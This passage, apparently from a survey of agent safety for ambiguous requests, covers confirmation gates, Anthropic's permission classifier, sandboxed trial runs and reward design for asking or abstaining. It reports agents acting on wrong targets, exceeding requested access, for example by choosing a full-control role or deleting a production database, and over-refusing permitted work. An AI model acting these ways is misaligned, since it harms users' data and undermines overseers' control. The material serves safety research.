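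### Requiring a clear winner

In June 2026 Suresh Babu and Indukuri proposed a gate that sits between choosing a tool and running it. It works like this:

1. List the targets the tool needs. An email needs a recipient, and a calendar cancellation needs an event.
2. Collect every record that could plausibly fit each target, including weak matches.
3. Score each candidate from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request.
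4. Accept the best candidate only if its score is above a threshold and it leads the runner-up by more than a set margin.
5. Run the call if every target passes. Otherwise, ask the user a question that uses details from the records to tell the candidates apart.

If s₁ and s₂ are the two highest scores, τ is the threshold and δ is the margin, step 4 requires:

s₁ > τ and s₁ − s₂ > δ

The threshold stops the agent from using a poor match just because nothing better turned up. The margin stops it from acting when the top two candidates have close scores. This can happen when the gate scores each candidate separately, because two people can then both score highly. If the scores were probabilities that summed to 1, the margin would add little, since a candidate above 80% would lead by at least 60 points. This table uses made-up scores, a threshold of 0.7 and a margin of 0.2.

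| Request | Best match | Runner-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Email Alex" | Chen, 0.90 | Kumar, 0.85 | Asks, because the lead is only 0.05 |
| "Email Alex in customer success" | Kumar, 0.95 | Chen, 0.30 | Accepts Kumar |
| "Email Sandy" | Sandra Ruiz, 0.55 | Chen, 0.05 | Asks, because 0.55 is too low |

The gate should check the launch document in the same way. The email tool lists an attachment as optional, but the gate also checks the things the user mentioned, so it should stop if two versions of the document score about equally. Under the published procedure, the agent asks as soon as it reaches an unsettled target, so the user would answer a question about Alex and then, after a second attempt, another about the document.

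The version the researchers tested was less independent than this design. It used a structured prompt instead of a separately trained scoring system. The prompt told the model to compare the candidates and hold back if none was clearly best, so the model's own judgment still decided most cases.

### What the gate stopped

The test gave 60 office tasks to five models under six methods, for 300 runs per method.

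| Method | Right target | Wrong target | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Show only tools relevant to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Show only tools needed for the next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Retrieve candidates, then act | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate on tools and targets, with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

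Retrieving the candidates made no difference by itself, because the agent still had to pick one. The gate prevented every wrong-target action, but the comparison overstates its benefit because the ungated agents were required to act. The 26% therefore doesn't show how often these models would choose wrongly if they could ask. Telling the agents to ask when unsure might have achieved much of the same improvement.

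The gate also held back far more often than the tasks required. The researchers counted holding back as a success only when nothing in the request or the records could identify the target. These successes added 8.3 percentage points to each gated method's score, equal to 25 runs (five tasks attempted by five models). The basic gate held back in 205 runs, so about 180 of those were on tasks with a recorded right answer.

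Ungated agents usually found that answer, choosing correctly in 222 of 275 runs on the 55 tasks that had one. Gated agents chose correctly in 95. The gate prevented 53 wrong choices and at least 127 right ones. The published error rates imply that at least 75 of those 127 involved document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicate records, where ungated agents made no mistakes. The paper reports no unnecessary questions, but it counts a question as unnecessary only if it had labeled the task unambiguous.

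By the same arithmetic, just eight calendar tasks produced 40 of the 78 wrong-target actions under direct action, because all five models picked the wrong event in each one. These tasks may repeat one misleading pattern, such as an internal launch meeting that looks like the launch itself. Some of the recorded answers may also be debatable.

The gate could still be worth having. It held the agent back 205 times and prevented 78 wrong-target actions, or about 2.6 questions per prevented action. Under the made-up losses used for the cost rule, a draft to the wrong person was as bad as five questions and a misdirected internal email as bad as 100, so preventing either mistake would justify the gate here. In ordinary work, where look-alike records are presumably rarer, each prevented mistake could take many more questions. The test covered a single decision and nobody answered the agent's questions,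 so 31.7% understates how many tasks a gated agent could finish with a user present.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri sort actions into four risk levels, from reading a record to deleting one, but use them only to weigh mistakes. A developer who follows the cost rule would also use the levels to set the threshold and the margin.

### Tracing each value to a source

Another kind of gate asks for evidence instead of a score. ProvenanceGuard, which She and colleagues described in July 2026, ignores tools that only read data and checks every other call in three stages. A language model makes the judgment at each stage:

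- **Tool:** Does the tool help with the step the agent is working on?
- **Values:** Does each value the agent had to find follow from the user's words or an earlier tool result?
- **Interpretation:** Does the same evidence support a different action?

If the user asks to send $30 and the agent enters $300, the check on values stops the payment. It wouldn't stop the email to Chen, because his address came from the contact search. The interpretation check would stop that email, because the evidence also supports emailing Kumar. The model doing that check doesn't see the action the agent proposed, so it can't make up a justification for it.

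This rule is stricter than a margin because it stops the call whenever the evidence leaves both Chen and Kumar possible, even if Chen is much more likely. In that respect, it is closer to the look-or-ask standard than to the cost rule.

The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asked a model whether an action was misaligned, meaning that it differed from what the user wanted or relied on an unjustified guess. The figures are averages over 11 models judging recorded agent runs.

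| Recorded runs | Number | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, mostly incomplete requests | 148 | Missed 44.3% | Missed 2.1% |
| Misaligned, office tasks | 62 | Missed 32.4% | Missed 18.7% |
| Aligned, from the same set as the incomplete requests | 34 | Stopped 10.9% | Stopped 14.5% |
| Successful, office tasks | 326 | Stopped 31.2% | Stopped 13.0% |

ProvenanceGuard's 2.1% miss rate is impressive, but the researchers chose test cases because they lacked necessary information, and about four in five of the resulting runs were misaligned. A gate that stopped every run would have missed none of them. The evidence that ProvenanceGuard is selective therefore comes from the few aligned runs, which it should have allowed. It stopped 14.5% of these, or about five runs, only one more than the single prompt stopped. The researchers found no statistically significant increase,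 but they warn that 34 cases may be too few to detect one.

The office results are more informative because they include 326 successful runs, and there the gate missed fewer mistakes and interrupted less. These results are averages, however, and performance varied widely with the model used for checking. The gate missed 0.3% of the misaligned office runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 51% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The gate also needs to know which step the agent is working on. The recordings didn't include this, so GPT-5 reconstructed it after seeing the agent's action, which may have made the action look better justified than it was.

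Even the lower rate of interruptions would be a nuisance if mistakes were rare. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 tasks would go wrong, then at the office rates the gate would stop about eight of those 10 and about 130 of the other 990. The gate also makes 3.6 model calls per case on average, which together cost about a cent with the commercial models tested.

Before an agent acts, a check can confirm that each value came from a source that should determine it. When an agent pays a supplier, for example, the account number should come from the saved payee record, not from a note in someone's message. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a check that works out which sources may set which arguments for each task. When they tested it against text planted by an attacker, the share of 144 cases in which the attacker's value reached an executed call fell from 93% to 9%.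 Completion of the same tasks without an attack also fell, from 90% to 83%. The same check might help with innocent errors, such as an agent taking a client's old address from an email thread when the contact list has the new one.

### Anthropic's permission classifier

In Claude Code's "auto mode", the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to a classifier, a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic, the user's prompt establishes what is authorized, and everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, the classifier would block the attempt to delete a job after the request "cancel my job".

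Taken literally, the rule would also block the email to Chen, because the user never chose him. It would block it even if the company had only one Alex, since the classifier isn't given search results. An agent that makes nearly nine tool calls per prompt, as in the SWE-chat data, chooses most of its arguments itself, so a literal rule would block almost everything. In practice, the classifier combines the rule with a list of actions to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, or changing shared resources and jobs that the agent didn't create.

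The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags a call, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before deciding whether to block it.

| | Ordinary tool calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

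The second look reduces blocked ordinary calls from about 850 to 40, but it lets through roughly five more of the 52 overeager actions. Because that sample is so small, the observed miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent for more than it covered. This is close to the problem the gate is meant to solve, because the classifier has to infer what the user approved. Anthropic says it tried changing the prompt and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

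A 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks also adds up over a long session. If wrongful blocks were independent, a session with 100 tool calls would have about a 33% chance of at least one. But the agent usually only has to retry after a wrongful block. It learns why the classifier refused and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the run ends if there is nobody to ask.

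Anthropic said in an August 2026 update that it had given the classifier more facts about the target. The classifier now receives a code repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work there. It also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination. These changes fit the proof by Zhao and colleagues that a safeguard can't distinguish two situations unless its input differs between them.

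Anthropic also reports that in real use, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those using the classifier contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those using manual approval. But flagged sessions aren't typical, and people who approve actions by hand may do different work. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full control of the account, and the classifier detected the mismatch. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though the classifier caught far more planted commands than the paid testers did.

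According to Anthropic's configuration guide, developers can set rules that always block an action or always prompt the user, and these rules run before the classifier. A company could use one to require the agent to ask before every payment, however confident the agent is about the payee.

*SteerBench-Work* (2026) names OpenAI's Codex Auto-review as another check of this kind, alongside Anthropic's. It also describes an outside stress test of Anthropic's classifier that used requests deliberately written to leave the target or extent of the action unclear. It points out that blocking a safe action may be the right decision in such a test, since a "false alarm" can mean that the gate blocked an action based on a guess that happened to be correct.

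### Looking at what a command would change

The text of a command often doesn't show everything the command will affect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files. In one project, the usual "clean" command deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in the project defines what the command does. A check that reads only the command can't tell the two projects apart.

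To check an agent's command, the Caper system saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in isolation with the network off, and records what changed. A separate model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves the changes, Caper keeps them. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

To test this, the researchers made 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command would delete or overwrite a file it shouldn't. They paired each task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. They then varied the information they gave to the same approving model.

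| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more damage than observing them, but it also led the model to block most of the harmless commands. Only observation separated the twins. The researchers designed these tasks around effects that the command doesn't reveal, so the improvement should be smaller on other tasks. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, harm fell from 19.7% with no check to 6.7% with Caper, and to between 14.8% and 18.8% with the gates that read only text.

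Showing the changes to the agent afterward and leaving it to undo any damage worked less well. In another system that did this, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended badly. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in damage.

A trial run would help in cases like the mirror whose links led into a live project. If the isolated copy had included both folders, the report would have listed thousands of deleted files outside the mirror. But Caper can't try out an email or a bank payment, because an effect can't be undone once it has left the isolated workspace. Even a perfect report of the Alex email would show only that Chen received a file, so the gate would still have to determine whether the user meant Chen.

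### When a second check makes things worse

Adding a second check to catch what the first one misses can block many more allowed actions than forbidden ones. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on 1,215 access requests with known right answers, 767 of which the rules allowed. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one forbidden request and refused 10 allowed ones. When a second model, GPT-OSS Safeguard, also had to agree, the one wrong approval was prevented, but 171 more allowed requests were refused. The second check would be worthwhile only if one wrong approval did more harm than 171 wrongful refusals.

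They also found that a gate can look safe because a fault makes it block actions. When a smaller model had to write a detailed review of each request, the gate stopped all 80 forbidden actions, but in 58 of those cases the software blocked the action because it couldn't read the model's answer. The same fault blocked permitted actions, and only 10 of 80 went ahead. After the researchers forced the answers into a fixed format, the gate still stopped all 80 forbidden actions and allowed 71 of the 80 permitted ones. Counting only the forbidden actions stopped would not have revealed the fault.

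It therefore makes sense to save the strictest checks for situations where agents guess worst. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for running software systems. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the target was unclear, and vague wording did much less harm if only one target fitted. The agents barely became more careful as the possible damage grew. On shared systems, such as those that deploy software or direct traffic, they went beyond the request in 60% to 77% of cases. The paper recommends keeping a person involved on shared systems and allowing full autonomy for tasks with a clearly limited target.

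A check that stops an action also needs a way to raise the problem with the user. In the same study, one model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs with software that had a built-in way to ask, but in 10.5% of runs with other software. In those runs, it often stopped without changing anything or telling the user what it needed.

### Protections in the service itself

The service that holds the data can protect it even when the agent makes an error and every gate around the agent fails to catch the error. The service can also use information that the agent and the gates lack. In the street check, for example, the customer database compares the shopper's address with its own records.

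After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting company Railway extended its existing delay on deletions to cover those requested directly by software. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the delay lasts 48 hours and now also covers backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that Railway widened the delay.

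The right delay before deleting something depends on how often people use it. Two days is plenty for a production database, but may be too short for an old branch that a colleague won't need for another month. An email service could also hold each message for a minute, but that would only help if the user rechecked the recipient in that time.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a backup snapshot may disappear along with the original data if the same login controls both. A company that relies on backups to make deletion safe should therefore keep at least one copy that the agent has no permission to delete.

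Some services require people to type a target's name before deleting it, as GitHub does for code repositories. When an agent requests the deletion, the user should type the name, since the agent would only repeat its own choice. The user then identifies the target, as when answering a clarifying question, instead of just approving a prompt.

Requiring a readable name could help even when no person reviews the request. If Railway had required the environment's name as well as the volume's identifier, the PocketOS agent would have had to look up the name or state its assumption. Railway could then have refused a request that listed "staging" as the environment for a volume that production was using.

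The most reliable protection is to limit what the agent's login can do. Railway offers access tokens that cover a whole account, a workspace, or one environment in a single project. Abdelwahab reports that the token in the PocketOS case covered the whole account and admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the narrower choices obvious. With a token limited to staging, Railway would have refused to delete a production volume regardless of what the agent had inferred about it.

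Limits on what an agent's login can do also need testing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends trying a forbidden change with the agent's ordinary login and confirming that the service refuses it. The developer should then check that the more powerful login can do its intended job but can't carry out similar destructive actions. If the agent has permission to delete two folders, though, these limits can't prevent it from deleting the wrong one.

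## Training models to ask or hold back

Developers can train a model to ask more often when a target is unclear, but similar training can also teach it to guess, or to ask about everything. The outcome depends on what the training rewards and which examples it uses.

### Why rewarding only success teaches guessing

Suppose a reinforcement learning task gives a reward of 1 if the agent acts on the right target and 0 otherwise. Nobody answers questions during training, so an agent that stops to ask also gets 0. A guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right does better than asking.

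To give the agent a good reason to ask, someone has to answer its questions, so that asking can lead to success. A penalty for wrong targets makes the reason stronger. Let c be the cost of a question and W the penalty. Asking earns 1 − c, and guessing earns p − (1 − p)W on average, so asking is better when:

p < (1 − c + W) / (1 + W)

If c is 0.1 and there is no penalty, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. With a penalty of W = 4, it should ask whenever it is less than 98% sure. This is the same cost rule as before, with q = c and L = 1 + W, because a wrong target loses the reward of 1 and adds the penalty. To match the made-up deletion that was as bad as 1,000 questions, W would have to be 99. If every mistake carried the same penalty, the agent would learn to be as sure before saving a draft as before deleting a folder.

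A model may not learn to ask for clarification even when a user is available to answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables, some of which left out a detail such as the year. A simulated user answered its clarifying questions, and well-formed questions carried no penalty. By the formula, the model should have asked whenever it had any doubt. But when training rewarded only the final answer, it asked for clarification on just 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. A likely reason is that a model can learn only from what it tries. Before this training, the model never asked for clarification in tests, so its five practice attempts at each question probably included few clarifying questions to reward.

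Rewarding success can also undo a model's existing caution. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained first on example conversations and then with a checklist reward for finishing tasks and using tools correctly. Its overall score on ToolSandbox, a test of tool use in conversation, rose from 50.4 to 61.2 out of 100, but its score on tasks that lacked necessary information fell from 95.7 to 55.6. This drop may exaggerate the loss of caution. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) point out in *When2Call* that ToolSandbox checks only whether the model makes a tool call on these tasks, so a model that does very little scores well.

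### How a reward for caution overshoots

Research on models that may decline to answer factual questions shows how the obvious remedy, rewarding the model for holding back, can go wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could get a perfect score by declining everything, but the 8-billion-parameter model in the experiment declined 55.2% of the questions in one set, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The paper's explanation is that the simplest way to earn more reward without changing much was to keep the confident answers and give up the doubtful ones.

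*KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards for right answers, wrong answers and declining to answer often led models to decline every question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply unless the reward also penalized declining to answer them.

One way to prevent this is to reward refusals only on questions that have no answer, as *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) does. That requires labeling every training question as answerable or not. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead measures how often the model gets each question right before training it to abstain, and uses that accuracy to set the reward for refusing. It then lowers the reward if the model starts refusing too often overall, and raises it if refusals are too rare.

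Li and colleagues used labels to reward asking at the right time. The model gained 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question. It lost 0.3 for answering an ambiguous question without asking, or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earned no bonus. Taken alone, this bonus favors asking whenever the question has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous. (If that chance is a, asking earns 0.6a − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3a.)

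They also rewarded each clarifying question based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the effect of each addition.

| Reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus useful questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Plus asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
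| Plus both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The full reward produced the best answers, but also many unnecessary clarifying questions. About 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous, so out of every 100, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 that needed it and 22 that didn't. If only 5% were ambiguous, it would ask on about 4 that needed it and 25 that didn't.

Li and colleagues' reward for useful questions resembles the one Deng and colleagues used for their clarifier, except that Li and colleagues calculated the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model instead of the model in training. When they tried using the model in training, the rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 87.3% to 23.3%. This suggests that the score becomes unreliable when the model that earns the reward also helps to calculate it, although Deng and colleagues' clarifier still improved with a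 reward of that kind.

### Making requests with a detail missing

Training of this kind needs thousands of requests for which someone knows whether a question is necessary. An inexpensive way to get them is to take a complete request, for which the correct tool call is already known, and remove something. Ross and colleagues did it like this:

1. Choose a tool call with at least two required arguments.
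2. Pick one of them to drop.
3. Have a language model rewrite the user's request without that detail.
4. Have it write a question that asks for the detail.

For example, "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday" could become "Book a table at Luigi's on Friday", and the right response would be "For how many people?" The researchers judged 92% of the resulting requests to be good quality.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AskToAct*, turned such requests into conversations in which the simulated user answers a question with the removed detail and the model then makes the original tool call. In some requests they replaced the detail with a vaguer phrase instead of deleting it. They also added mistakes to some conversations, such as a question about something the user had already said, and followed each with a correction. They didn't train the model to produce the mistakes, so it learns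 to recover from bad questions without learning to ask them.

*Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which prompts a language model to write a request that lacks required details from the start, and then the clarifying question. In one example, a user asks for the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% interest. The assistant asks for the down payment and the length of the loan, the user gives $8,000 and 60 months, and the assistant makes the tool call.

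Crouse and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 conversations, only some of which were missing a detail. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark. On conversations with a missing argument, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 7% to 30.5% and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 11% to 24%, but Granite 4.1 3B's fell from 19% to 16.5%.

The clarification examples may explain only a little of the improvement. In a smaller experiment, the researchers left out these examples along with others that simulated tool errors. Scores fell by 3 points on conversations with a missing argument, but by 6 on ordinary conversations.

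### What this data leaves out

In all these examples, the model can find the missing information by comparing the request with the tool's list of required arguments. "Email Alex the launch document" would pass that check because it names a recipient. The ambiguity appears only when a search returns two people called Alex. A model trained only to spot missing arguments may never learn to check whether a name matches more than one person.

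Ross and colleagues' method also drops only required arguments. It wouldn't teach a model to ask which version of the launch document to attach, because the email tool marks attachments as optional.

Some missing details are in the records, and the agent should look them up. If training always pairs a missing detail with a question, the model may learn to ask the user instead. The paper on uncertainty-aligned training describes a baseline model that asked for zip codes even though it had a tool for finding them. It then failed to carry out later steps and hadn't filled the user's car with fuel by the end of the conversation.

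The share of complete requests matters too. Zhang and colleagues built 3,684 requests, of which only 296 (8%) were complete. A model trained on this mix could do well by assuming that something is always missing, though the planted mistakes should discourage questions about details the user has already given.

The financial questions that Li and colleagues used come closer to the Alex problem. "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" is ambiguous only because the table lists both 2018 and 2019. A model that was prompted but not trained to clarify asked for "more context", got no useful information from the reply, and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure. But it was given the whole table, so it didn't need to search, and a wrong answer wouldn't have changed anyone's records.

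A developer could make similar examples for agents by adding a second matching record to a finished task, as Zhao and colleagues did when they tested retail agents. The training set should also include the original version with one record. The agent should then act on the request in one version and ask a question about the same request in the other, so the model could only do well by reading the search results.

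### Preference training on When2Call

Ross and colleagues used their data to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each request, the model could answer directly, call a tool, ask for a missing detail, or say that it couldn't help. They compared two training methods. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the right response. In preference training, each example pairs the right response with a wrong one, such as a question with a tool call that contains an invented value, and the model learns to favor the right one.

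| Model and training | Right kind of response on When2Call | Correct calls on BFCL | Held back on BFCL when no tool was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool training | 47.8% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, fine-tuning on When2Call | 67.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference training | 69.1% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, ordinary tool training | 49.1% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, fine-tuning on When2Call | 68.2% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
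| 8B, preference training | 70.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Fine-tuning made both models better at holding back but worse at making correct calls. Performance on correct calls dropped by 6.2 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. Preference training reduced the drop to 3.9 points for the smaller model and eliminated it for the larger.

The method may not explain all of the gain. To protect the models' ability to call tools, the researchers added preference examples in which the right response was a tool call and the wrong one had a missing or incorrect argument. These examples might have helped with fine-tuning as well. The same procedure and language model also produced both the training data and the When2Call test, so part of the gain may come from the models recognizing the test's style. The BFCL results are better evidence that the models learned something more general.

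### TRUST

TRUST, the method in the paper on uncertainty-aligned training, addresses a side effect of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on When2Call, rewarding it for choosing the right kind of response. Its choices improved a little, but it became confident in wrong choices as well as right ones. The overlap between its confidence in right and wrong choices rose from 34.5% to 70.2%, which would make its confidence much less useful for deciding when to ask.

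TRUST measures confidence by perplexity, which is 1 if the model was certain of every token it wrote and higher if it was less sure. For each request, the model writes four responses, and each one earns:

reward = format + answer + k × choice

The first two parts cover the layout of the response and how well it matches the reference response. The choice part is 3 if the model picked the right kind of response. It is 2 if the model confused calling a tool with answering directly, or asking with saying it can't help. Any other mistake scores 1. The factor k depends on m, the average perplexity of wrong choices minus that of right ones:

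k = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/0.1))

The value of k is 0.88 when wrong choices have a perplexity 0.2 higher than right ones, 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.12 when right choices have a perplexity 0.2 higher. The model therefore gets the largest reward for a right choice when it is less sure of the wrong ones.

The formula doesn't make it obvious why this should work, because all the responses to a request share the same k, so no single response gets a higher reward for being less confident. The case for TRUST therefore depends on its results.

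The reward also doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In the part that scores the choice between calling and asking, a tool call earns 3 if calling was right and 1 if the model should have asked. A question earns 3 if asking was right and 1 if the model should have called. This part alone favors acting whenever a call is more than 50% likely to be right, far below the 90% or 98% threshold in the earlier calculation.

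The table compares TRUST with the untrained model, SAGE-Agent (Suri and colleagues' question-scoring method, which needs no training), and reinforcement learning without k.

| Method | When2Call accuracy | ToolSandbox overall | ToolSandbox, information missing | BFCL, argument missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 69.4 | 52.9 | 90.8 | 35.0 |
| SAGE-Agent | 73.4 | 52.5 | 71.1 | 19.0 |
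| Training without k | 72.5 | 39.4 | 96.0 | 25.0 |
| TRUST | 80.8 | 56.4 | 94.4 | 45.5 |

Training without k made the model too cautious. It got the best score when information was missing, but its overall ToolSandbox score fell by more than 13 points. On longer BFCL conversations, it scored 22.8, down from 52.0 before training. TRUST avoided most of this decline, scoring 49.6 on the same conversations. It also reduced the overlap in confidence to 35.3%, about the same as before training.

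However, TRUST did worse than some alternatives when the model had no tools. The model still tried to call one in 17.8% of cases, compared with 5.7% when trained without k and none for SAGE-Agent.

In a second experiment, the researchers added the TRUST reward to the checklist training that had made the 8-billion-parameter model less cautious. Another language model labeled the right kind of response for up to two important turns in each conversation. The score on ToolSandbox tasks with missing information rose from 55.6 to 90.7. The overall score also rose, from 61.2 to 68.3, so in this case rewarding the decision to ask didn't make the model worse at finishing tasks.

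The paper also describes a user who wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but hadn't named the company. A baseline model picked Apple, looked up its stock symbol and added it. The user then said they meant Zeta Corp, and the model added that too but left Apple on the list. The model trained with TRUST asked for the company's name first. The baseline model had invented the company name, but it got the symbol AAPL from a real lookup, so a check that only traced the symbol to its source would have accepted it.

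### New tools and unnecessary questions

A cautious model is of limited use if it asks well only with the tools it trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on 303 requests from two other collections and report that it also works with tools it has never seen. The airline tasks that Deng and colleagues used were also new to their clarifier. With the information-gain reward, agents completed 17.3% of these tasks, compared with 14.3% without a clarifier. When the reward came from another language model's ratings of the questions, agents did just as well on retail tasks but completed only 8% of the airline ones. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few airline tasks, but a reward for questions that merely look good seems to work poorly on new tasks.

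In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 120 tasks, each with several details missing or contradictory. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about one of these gaps and lost 0.1 for any other question. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, asking a question therefore raised the expected reward if the question had more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap.

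Despite this generous reward, a larger share of the trained model's questions were relevant, and it found more of the gaps. A model trained only on database queries also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less than on the kind of task it had practiced. This is good evidence that part of the skill is general. But every task had something to ask about, so the experiment can't show whether the model would avoid asking questions when a request was complete.

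Li and colleagues tested this on two sets of general-knowledge questions that the model hadn't trained on. The model asked for clarification on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other, and when it had to answer directly, it was about as accurate as the original model. The 9.4% may be too low, because another dataset built from the same source labels most of its questions as ambiguous.

Training seems to teach models to separate necessary from unnecessary questions better than prompting does. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of data-science agents, agents prompted to ask questions asked many on complete tasks as well as ambiguous ones. When the prompt discouraged questions, agents often silently picked an interpretation. On the financial questions, a model that could choose freely whether to ask did so more often when the question was clear (41%) than when it was ambiguous (33%). After training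 with the full reward, it asked on 26% of clear questions and 87% of ambiguous ones.

### Real users

None of these experiments tested the trained models with real users. The simulated users were mostly cooperative and knew the answer, whereas real users may not know it, may reply vaguely, or may have left. With c = 0.1 and no penalty, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 90% if users always know the answer, but only below 80% if they know it half the time and the agent otherwise has to guess. A model trained with the first kind of user would therefore ask the second kind unnecessarily when its confidence was between 80% and 90%.

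How much a question burdens the user also varies. The experiments applied either no penalty for questions or a fixed one that the researchers chose, and the simulated users never got tired of answering. Someone who sends an agent 50 requests a day will probably mind unnecessary questions much more than someone who sends one a week.

Li and colleagues also warn that their labels reflect the annotators' idea of what is ambiguous. A model trained on these labels may treat some groups of users differently because of how they phrase requests, for example by asking them more clarifying questions. The researchers advise developers to adjust the size of the bonus to suit the people who will use the system.

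## Testing whether agents ask and act at the right times

Testing whether an agent knows when to ask requires both clear and unclear requests. If every request is unclear, an agent that always asks would get a perfect score, even though it would annoy every user whose request was clear. An agent that never asks can get full marks if every request is clear.

### Why each request needs a twin

A better test gives the agent each request in two situations. For example, the agent gets "Email Alex" at a company with one Alex, where it should send the email, and at a company with two, where it should ask which one. This table shows how four imaginary agents would score on 100 such pairs.

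| Agent | Right when it should act | Right when it should ask | Average | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always asks | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Asks at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Reads the records but makes some mistakes | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The last two rows assume that mistakes in the two halves are independent. An agent that acts with probability a, whatever the request, gets both halves right with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%. A score well above that means the agent responds to the difference between the twins.

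The two test cases in each pair should differ as little as possible. If the unclear requests were usually shorter, an agent could do well by asking whenever a request was short. When the agent has to infer the target, the best pair uses the same request and changes only the records, as in the reservation tests by Zhao and colleagues.

Researchers still use two older tests of missing details, ToolSandbox and the missing-parameter tasks of the Berkeley leaderboard, but both have limits. Ross and colleagues noted that ToolSandbox rewards models that do very little. Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) point out in *CAR-bench* that the Berkeley conversations were collected in advance, so each one continues an idealized history instead of responding to what the agent does.

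### How often agents get both halves right

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough paired test so far. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces, such as an email account or a file store. One task in each pair is complete, and the other has a single change that gives the agent a reason to hold back. The reasons fall into eight kinds, including a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, a broken tool, and contradictory records.

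The researchers used GPT-5.4 to write the tasks, starting from requests in eight older benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check them. Software then carried out each complete task to confirm that it was possible. Three of the researchers each reviewed 100 pairs and judged between 94% and 98% of them to be well designed.

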